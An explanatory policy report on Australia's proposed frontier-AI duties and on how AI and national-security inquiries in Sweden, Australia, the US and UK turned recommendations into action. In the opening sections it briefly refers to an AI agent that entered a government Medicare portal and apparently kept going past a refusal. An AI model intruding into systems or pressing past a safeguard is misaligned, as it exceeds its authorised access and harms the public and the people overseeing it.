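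It also remains unclear whether the intrusion was a crime. In September, ministers said a taskforce would consider whether it had broken the law and whether to involve the police. In early November, the Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation. Several AI experts had called for a prosecution. There may be good legal reasons not to prosecute, but the government should explain them before it asks parliament for a new offence, so that parliament knows which gap in the law the offence would fill.

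The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes *Information Age*, asked where the people to test models and investigate incidents will come from. The society has an interest in professional standards, but the question is a good one, because evaluators with access like an AI company employee's need similar skills, and AI companies can pay much more than a regulator.

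### What was still only a proposal in early December

None of the six duties was law. The November announcement came without a draft bill, and Albanese said the government was still writing the legislation (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*). UA.News had described a plan to introduce a bill by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027. On 1 December, however, *Information Age* expected only further details of the standards by the end of the year and the introduction of the bill in 2027.

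The law's effect will depend on definitions that are still missing. "Frontier AI company" could be defined by a model's abilities, the developer's revenue, or the number of calculations used in training. A threshold based on calculations is easy to check, but it could miss a smaller model with a dangerous skill. A threshold based on abilities would be closer to the concern, but someone would have to test a model to know whether the law applied.

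The government also had not said which risks count as serious, which incidents companies must report, how many hours "rapidly" means, or how large the penalties would be. It had not decided whether directors could be personally liable. For example, if the agent in the Medicare portal had been stopped at the first refusal, it is unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report the attempt.

The regulator did not exist, and the "failure to prevent" offence was an option for officials to consider. The committee had recommended placing evaluators inside companies but had not received an answer. If another developer's agent had entered a government website that week, the proposed standards would not have required the developer to tell anyone in Australia.

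## What happens after the report and what earlier commissions achieved

As of December 2026, Australian ministers had announced six duties for AI companies, but nobody had published a bill. Many recommendations stall at this stage. How far a recommendation gets depends partly on what the inquiry prepared before it closed.

### From a recommendation to a working measure

If an inquiry recommended that electricity companies show they can restore supply without their control-room computers, several things would have to happen before any engineer reinstalled a switch.

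- **Government response.** Ministers state whether they accept the recommendation. "Accepted" is useful only if they also keep the deadline and confirm that the regulator will do the work. "Noted" commits them to nothing.
- **Consultation.** Electricity companies might point out that some substations have no room for manual switches. They might also ask for five extra years.
- **Draft law.** Government lawyers check whether the regulator can already impose the requirement. If it can, the government can skip this step and save a year or more.
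- **Budget.** Someone has to find the £20 million, from taxes or from electricity bills.
- **Follow-up.** Someone outside the company times the engineers, and someone outside the government asks for the results.

A government can act on recommendations before it formally responds to them. In May 2026, the Attorney-General's Department (2026) in Australia announced a response to a committee's report on a privacy bill that parliament had passed in November 2024. The government had already put the committee's recommendations into effect through amendments. A late response therefore doesn't prove that nothing happened, but until it arrives, people outside government are left unsure what was done.

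### Sending a report out for comment

Sweden has the most orderly consultation step, a round of written comments called *remiss*. Officials then revise the proposals, and the government usually sends drafts of important laws to the Council on Legislation, a panel of senior judges, before submitting them to parliament.

Comments on an inquiry's report can be due months after it is delivered. An inquiry on using data to prevent benefit fraud delivered its report on 12 November 2025, and comments were due by 27 February 2026, about 15 weeks later. Another inquiry proposed how to fit Swedish law to the EU's AI Act, and the government asked for comments by 23 February 2026. The Government Offices of Sweden's *Action plan for Sweden's AI Strategy* lists both deadlines.

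Fifteen weeks is a reasonable time to spend finding out that a definition doesn't work. If an inquiry proposed that hospitals report every "AI incident" within a day, a hospital could reply that its staff would have to report each spelling mistake in a discharge letter. It is much better to learn this from the hospital's reply than from a year of useless reports. Consultation is too slow for an urgent weakness, but Sweden can act on one without it, as its orders to the signals intelligence agency in the summer of 2026 showed.

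### The Swedish AI Commission

The Swedish government appointed an AI Commission on 7 December 2023, with the industrialist Carl-Henric Svanberg as chair and ten other members, including professors, company executives, a trade union leader and one information security specialist. The deadline was 1 July 2025, but the commission delivered its roadmap on 26 November 2024, seven months early. According to AI-kommissionen (2025), the commission hurried because it considered weak political leadership one of the biggest obstacles to Swedish AI and wanted to give the government the basis for a national strategy.

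Threats were a small part of the commission's mandate. The government's directive, *Förstärkt AI-förmåga i Sverige* (Regeringen, 2023), contains five assignments. Four required proposals of some kind, on research and infrastructure, international rules, the use of AI in public administration, and investment. The fifth concerned security and democracy, and only required the commission to analyse how AI could help and identify questions for further research.

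Sweden's AI commission made 75 proposals. It treated security as one of ten parts of an AI "ecosystem", alongside others such as electricity, data and venture capital. Its cost analysis covers research centres, posts for researchers, graduate schools, a shared AI workshop for public bodies, and Sweden's contribution to EU digital projects, none of which is mainly a defence against a threat. To measure success, it suggested following Sweden's place in the Global AI Index, which had fallen from 15th in 2020 to 25th in 2024. The commission called the ranking a measure rather than the goal, but a country could rise in the index even if its hospitals became easier to attack.

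Reporting early also left some work for later. The commission had to follow its roadmap with a separate report in February 2025 to meet the legal requirement for an analysis of consequences, and it conceded that many of the proposals needed further investigation before they could become law. Reporting early was probably the right choice for a strategy, but somebody would still have to write the definitions for a recommendation that companies must obey, such as a duty to report incidents.

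The government published its national strategy in February 2026, 15 months after the roadmap. *Sweden's AI Strategy* (Government Offices of Sweden, 2026) lists the roadmap as one of two documents the government based it on. The action plan says that its measures, most of them adopted in 2025, address "major parts" of the commission's proposals. It doesn't match the measures to the 75 proposals, so readers can't tell how many the government carried out.

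The shared AI workshop shows what a well-supported proposal looks like. The government gave the job to two named agencies, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency and the Swedish Tax Agency, provided money, and set 2030 as the date for full operation. The plan's section on security and defence is thinner. It has five measures:

- a law letting the police use facial recognition in public places in real time
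- research on new technologies for defence
- protection of sensitive technology from improper transfer
- support against foreign information influence
- a media literacy programme, with an extra SEK 2 million a year.

For comparison, the government told its innovation agency to spend at least SEK 570 million in 2026 on a research programme for advanced digitalisation, including industrial AI.

None of the five measures deals specifically with AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. The strategy says that worries about "future existential risks need to be taken seriously", but then offers guidance and public education on how to use AI. Educating users is worthwhile, but they can do little about a model that escapes its developer.

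The commission answered the questions it was given, so it would be unfair to blame it for this. The result, more than two years later, shows how much the terms of reference determine what an inquiry produces. The follow-up arrangements are better, since two agencies support the work and the government must review the strategy every year. However, a review limited to the strategy's existing goals would miss any threat the strategy had left out.

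### The Australian Senate committee of 2024

The Australian Senate's Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence had a harder time. Created in March 2024, it issued an interim report that October and a final report in November. Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) made 13 recommendations. The first was a dedicated law on high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy, with general-purpose models on the list of high-risk uses. None was specifically about cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control.

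When the committee reported, the government was itself considering such a law, but it later changed its mind. By August 2025, according to Startup Daily's *The Australian government is backing away from its AI regulation plans* (2025), the governing party's members of parliament were divided, and the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had called for AI laws to be a last resort. The committee was also divided, which gave the government another reason not to legislate. In *Dissenting report*, the Coalition senators McGrath and Reynolds said any AI policy should protect security and democracy without giving up the technology's opportunities.

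The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response on 1 April 2026, about 16 months after the final report, although the Senate expects a response within three months. The government grouped the recommendations into seven themes and described its activity under each, but did not say which recommendations it accepted. The last column of the table is therefore an interpretation.

| What the committee wanted | What the government answered | Result in April 2026 |
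|---|---|---|
| A dedicated law on high-risk AI | Existing laws remain the foundation | Declined, without saying so |
| More support for Australian AI | A list of grants and a new funding round | Largely accepted |
| Workplace safety law applied to AI | A review is considering it | Undecided |
| Developers disclose and pay for copyrighted training material | Talks continue; no new copyright exception for AI training | Partly accepted, with no duty to disclose |
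| A legal framework for automated government decisions, and a body to monitor them | The government had accepted this after the Robodebt inquiry and was still developing the framework | Accepted but unfinished |
| Voluntary codes on labelling AI content before the next election | Guidance for businesses, published after the election | Overtaken |

The last row comes from the interim report, whose recommendations barnoldlaw's *Fakes* (2024) reproduces. The government's response came 11 months after Australia voted in May 2025, too late for that recommendation to matter. The response mentions a 2024 bill that would have required labels on digitally altered election material, but the bill lapsed when the election was called. The government also reported that a taskforce had found no sign of AI interfering with the running of the election.

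The response also used some old evidence. It cites an official study that expected the largest effects on employment to be at least a decade away. The study was based on the abilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. An inquiry can't stop a government from answering late, but it can state with each recommendation which facts would change it, so that an out-of-date answer is easier to spot.

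The most important part of the response lasted 15 weeks, until Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised AI legislation on 15 July (Pearls and Irritations, *Australia’s new AI rules protect data centres, not citizens*, 2026). By August, lawyers were telling clients that purpose-built regulation was "back on the horizon" (Baker McKenzie, *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy*, 2026).

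The 2024 committee's main recommendation came back within two years, but aimed at the companies that build the most advanced models rather than at high-risk uses. The committee may have kept the idea under discussion. It is at least as likely that ministers changed their minds because of the technology, and would have done the same if the committee had never met.

A clearer response would have helped either way, because critics would have known which decisions to dispute. In May, the Attorney-General's Department showed that the same government could write one, reporting that ministers agreed to two of the opposition's 12 extra recommendations on the privacy bill, disagreed with two and noted seven.

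### Five American commissions on national threats

The United States has a longer record of commissions on threats to the country. These five are the closest precedents for an AI inquiry.

| Commission | Report | Members | Recommendations | Share carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hart-Rudman, on national security | 2001 | 14 former politicians, officers and other experts | 50 | No agreed count; the best known became law after the 2001 attacks |
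| 9/11 Commission | 2004 | 10, five from each party | 41 | All but nine by 2011, according to a group led by its former chairs |
| Cyberspace Solarium Commission | 2020 | 14, including four legislators | 82 | 35% in 2025, down from 48% in 2024 |
| National Security Commission on AI | 2021 | 15, many from technology companies | Dozens | No agreed count |
| National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology | 2025 | 12 seats, four of them held by legislators | 49 | Too early; Congress adopted several in December 2025 |

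The Solarium Commission has the best figures on implementation because a successor body, CSC 2.0, has graded its recommendations every year. CSC 2.0 counted 30.5 per cent of them as fully implemented in 2022 (Edwards, 2024, *Cyberspace Solarium Commission Report*) and 48 per cent in 2024. In 2025 the share fell to 35 per cent, from about 39 recommendations to about 29. CyberScoop noted that this was the first time in five annual reports that CSC 2.0 had found the country going backwards.

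The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, published the latest grades in October 2025 in its *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*. Besides the 35 per cent, the report rates 34 per cent as nearing implementation and 17 per cent as on track. The commission's success rate could therefore be given as 35 or 86 per cent, depending on whether those two groups are counted.

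"Implemented" also means less than it sounds, because a recommendation qualifies once it is in an enacted law or an executive order, or once the government has taken other definitive action. The commission's best-known success is the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Congress created in the defence act for 2021. According to FDD, the office can review agencies' cyber budgets but cannot make them change their spending, and has no mandate to reconcile conflicting regulations. It therefore still has to persuade other parts of the government. In November 2026 its director, Sean Cairncross, was leaving the government after clashing with other officials over AI security, according to *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026).

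The reversals in 2025 happened because the Trump administration cut staff and money at the main cyber defence agency and abolished a council that gave companies legal protection when they shared information with the government. Some operators of critical infrastructure then shared less. Important posts were also vacant. CSC 2.0 is hardly neutral, since former leaders of the commission are assessing whether their own recommendations were adopted. But that would tempt them to report progress, so their report of decline is fairly believable.

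The commission on AI, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, shows why a high score would not prove influence. In March 2021 its final report called for large investments in American chip factories, and in 2022 Congress approved about $52 billion for the industry. But members of Congress had introduced a bill for chip subsidies in June 2020, nine months before the report, and chip companies had lobbied for it. The commission probably helped, but it does not deserve credit for the whole law.

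That commission is also a poor model for studying threats. It focused mainly on keeping ahead of China, and its members included executives of Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, who stood to gain a good deal from more government spending on AI. The biotechnology commission similarly emphasized competition. It asked for at least $15 billion over five years, and the four legislators among its members could introduce its proposals as bills themselves.

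### Warnings before a disaster and reports after one

The Hart-Rudman commission warned, before the September 11 attacks, of much the same danger that the 9/11 Commission investigated afterwards. In September 1999, it predicted that Americans would probably die in attacks on their own soil, perhaps in large numbers. In January 2001, it proposed a national homeland security agency, and in March Representative Mac Thornberry introduced a bill to create one. The bill did not advance that spring, and in May President George W. Bush asked Vice President Dick Cheney to lead a separate review of preparations for terrorism.

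Congress created a Department of Homeland Security within 15 months of the attacks of 11 September. The 9/11 Commission reported in July 2004, as victims' families campaigned for its proposals and an election approached. Within five months, the president had signed a law that reorganised the intelligence agencies under a single director.

Recommendations that governments ignore at first can still be useful after a disaster. The Hart-Rudman report was useful in 2002 because somebody had already thought about how a homeland security agency might work. FDD has a category for recommendations that face significant barriers but are "ready to be taken up if future crises spur action". If ministers ignore an AI inquiry's chapter on loss of control in 2027, it might still be the only plan available in 2029, which is a reason to write it in enough detail for an official to use under pressure.

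A disaster doesn't remove every obstacle to reform. When former members of the 9/11 Commission graded the government in December 2005, they gave one A-minus, 12 Bs, nine Cs, 12 Ds and five Fs, with two grades incomplete. Congress had been much keener to reorganise the intelligence agencies than to reorganise its own committees. Hasty reform can also cause problems. The new Department of Homeland Security absorbed the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and critics later blamed the merger for part of the poor response to Hurricane Katrina.

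The Solarium Commission got results without a catastrophe. Congress first passed the defence act containing more than two dozen of its provisions on 11 December 2020. Two days later the public learned of SolarWinds, a Russian espionage campaign that had broken into several federal departments through a software update. The hack surely helped later proposals win support, but Congress had already passed the first and largest batch.

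An AI inquiry may be able to both investigate past incidents and warn about future ones. Small incidents such as the Medicare portal break-in are worth investigating partly because they make a warning easier to believe while there is still time to act.

### What studies of British inquiries found

The broadest study is British, a 2017 Institute for Government review of 68 public inquiries held since 1990, which had made more than 2,600 recommendations. *Government must act on public inquiry recommendations* puts the inquiries' total cost at £639 million. That is roughly £250,000 per recommendation, though this overstates the cost of the advice because much of the money went on establishing facts.

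One inquiry in seven took five years or more to publish its findings, according to IFSEC Global's *Exhaustive public inquiries undermined by “patchy” follow-up, says report* (2017). The average for the period was about two years, in the account of BBC's *Public inquiries not delivering change, report warns*, which counts 69 inquiries rather than 68. Later averages are longer. In December 2025, the Institute for Government concluded that inquiries were taking more time, costing more and too often failing to bring about meaningful change. Ministers had announced seven new ones that year, according to McKee, Pannell and Norris (2025), in *How can the government ensure inquiries are set up to succeed?*

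The most quoted finding is that parliamentary select committees fully followed up only six of the 68 inquiries. This figure measures whether a committee checked, and departments may have carried out recommendations that no committee followed up, so it is not a failure rate of 91 per cent. It does mean that the public has no independent account of what happened to most of the 2,600 recommendations.

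The Institute for Government's *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change* cites the inquiry into Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust where patients had suffered appalling neglect, as a good example of follow-up. The health department published an interim plan within a month and a detailed two-volume plan nine months later, and parliament's health committee held its own investigation of the findings. An AI inquiry could reasonably ask for the same timetable. A month is long enough for a government to decide who will handle each recommendation, even if it needs longer to decide how to respond.

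The House of Lords committee that studied statutory inquiries in 2024, when 18 were under way, took evidence from people who had run, taken part in or studied inquiries, so its conclusions are informed judgements rather than measurements. It thought inquiries failed "chiefly because when they report there is no obligation on government to act" (quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *Peers criticise failure to follow up on public inquiry recommendations*). Emma Norris of the Institute for Government told the committee that inquiries keep repeating similar recommendations because nobody carried out the earlier ones. UK Parliament's *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes* reports her evidence and the committee's view that failing to implement accepted recommendations is inexcusable.

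A House of Lords committee proposed deadlines for inquiries and a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor what governments do with the results (UK Parliament, *Lords committee calls for major overhaul of public inquiries*, 2024). The Lords committee's chair, Lord Norton, thought the new body could have a "deterrent effect" on ministers who might otherwise stop paying attention. That seems plausible, because a minister who knows that MPs will later ask about specific parts of a report has a reason to read them.

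The UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025), published in February, commits ministers to examining how to hold governments to account for recommendations they have accepted. Lord Norton said ministers had agreed with all the committee's principal recommendations but worried about delivery, according to UK Parliament's *Government response to House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025). 5 Essex Chambers' *What's on the horizon for the conduct of Public Inquiries?* (2024) describes how successive governments had already failed to carry out the recommendations of an earlier Lords committee, which reported on the same subject in 2014.

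### What seems to help

**Ready-drafted law.** The Solarium and AI commissions both gave Congress legislative text as well as arguments. A legislator can attach a finished clause to a bill already moving through Congress, such as the annual defence act, which moves forward nearly every year. A draft doesn't guarantee passage, though. A bill for the Hart-Rudman proposal existed six months before the attacks, and Congress didn't pass it. Drafting still seems worth paying for, and an inquiry could write clauses for its two or three most important recommendations and leave the rest as prose.

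**Legislators as members.** Four members of Congress served on the Solarium Commission, and some of them also sat on the committees that wrote the defence act. They could defend the commission's proposals in negotiations that outside experts would never hear about. Zoë Baird's proposed commission on AI would also include legislators. But every member of the Australian committee was a legislator, and its main recommendation still went unanswered for 16 months. The members' influence over a particular bill is probably what matters. The Swedish commission had no sitting legislators among its listed members, yet the government took up much of its roadmap, perhaps because ministers had asked for that kind of advice.

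Each recommendation needs a named owner with the authority to carry it out. Sweden's AI workshop had two agencies responsible for it, a budget and a date. Australia's response to its Senate committee listed 21 agencies that had been consulted, but the list didn't make any of them responsible for acting. An owner without authority doesn't achieve much, as the American cyber director's office shows. For the power grid, the owner should be the regulator that can fine the company, rather than a coordinating unit that can only call meetings.

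**A successor body should track what happens to the inquiry's recommendations.** CSC 2.0 couldn't prevent the reversals of 2025, but without it few people would have known that they amounted to a quarter of the earlier gains. Former members of the 9/11 Commission did something similar by issuing grades. Both efforts were private, so they depended on donors and on people who had other jobs. A parliamentary committee would be more durable and could summon the minister. It could also work with former inquiry members, who would supply the detail. Whoever does the tracking should count results separately from laws passed and offices created.

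The evidence for all four is weak. Ireton's briefing on what makes recommendations more likely to lead to change draws on practitioners' testimony, parliamentary debates, inquiry reports and government responses. These sources are useful for ideas, but they cannot show what would have happened to the same recommendation without a draft bill or a tracking body. The five American commissions are too few for statistical analysis, and they differed in almost everything else, including the party in power and the public mood.

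The share of recommendations carried out is useful to know but a bad target, because easier recommendations are more likely to succeed whatever an inquiry does. A commission can raise its share by proposing what the government already plans, as the Australian committee might have done if it had reported in August 2026 instead of November 2024. A commission that proposes something difficult and necessary will look worse by this measure.

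Better evidence would not be expensive to collect. An inquiry could publish a list with its report showing which recommendations the government had already promised, which have draft clauses, which have an owner with legal powers, and how hard it expects each to be to implement. An independent researcher could return after one, three and five years and compare recommendations from the same report, which all face the same government and political climate. The comparison would still be imperfect because the inquiry would have chosen which recommendations to draft clauses for. But if several countries did this for their AI inquiries, the next inquiry would have more evidence than a few American anecdotes and 68 British inquiries whose results were rarely checked.
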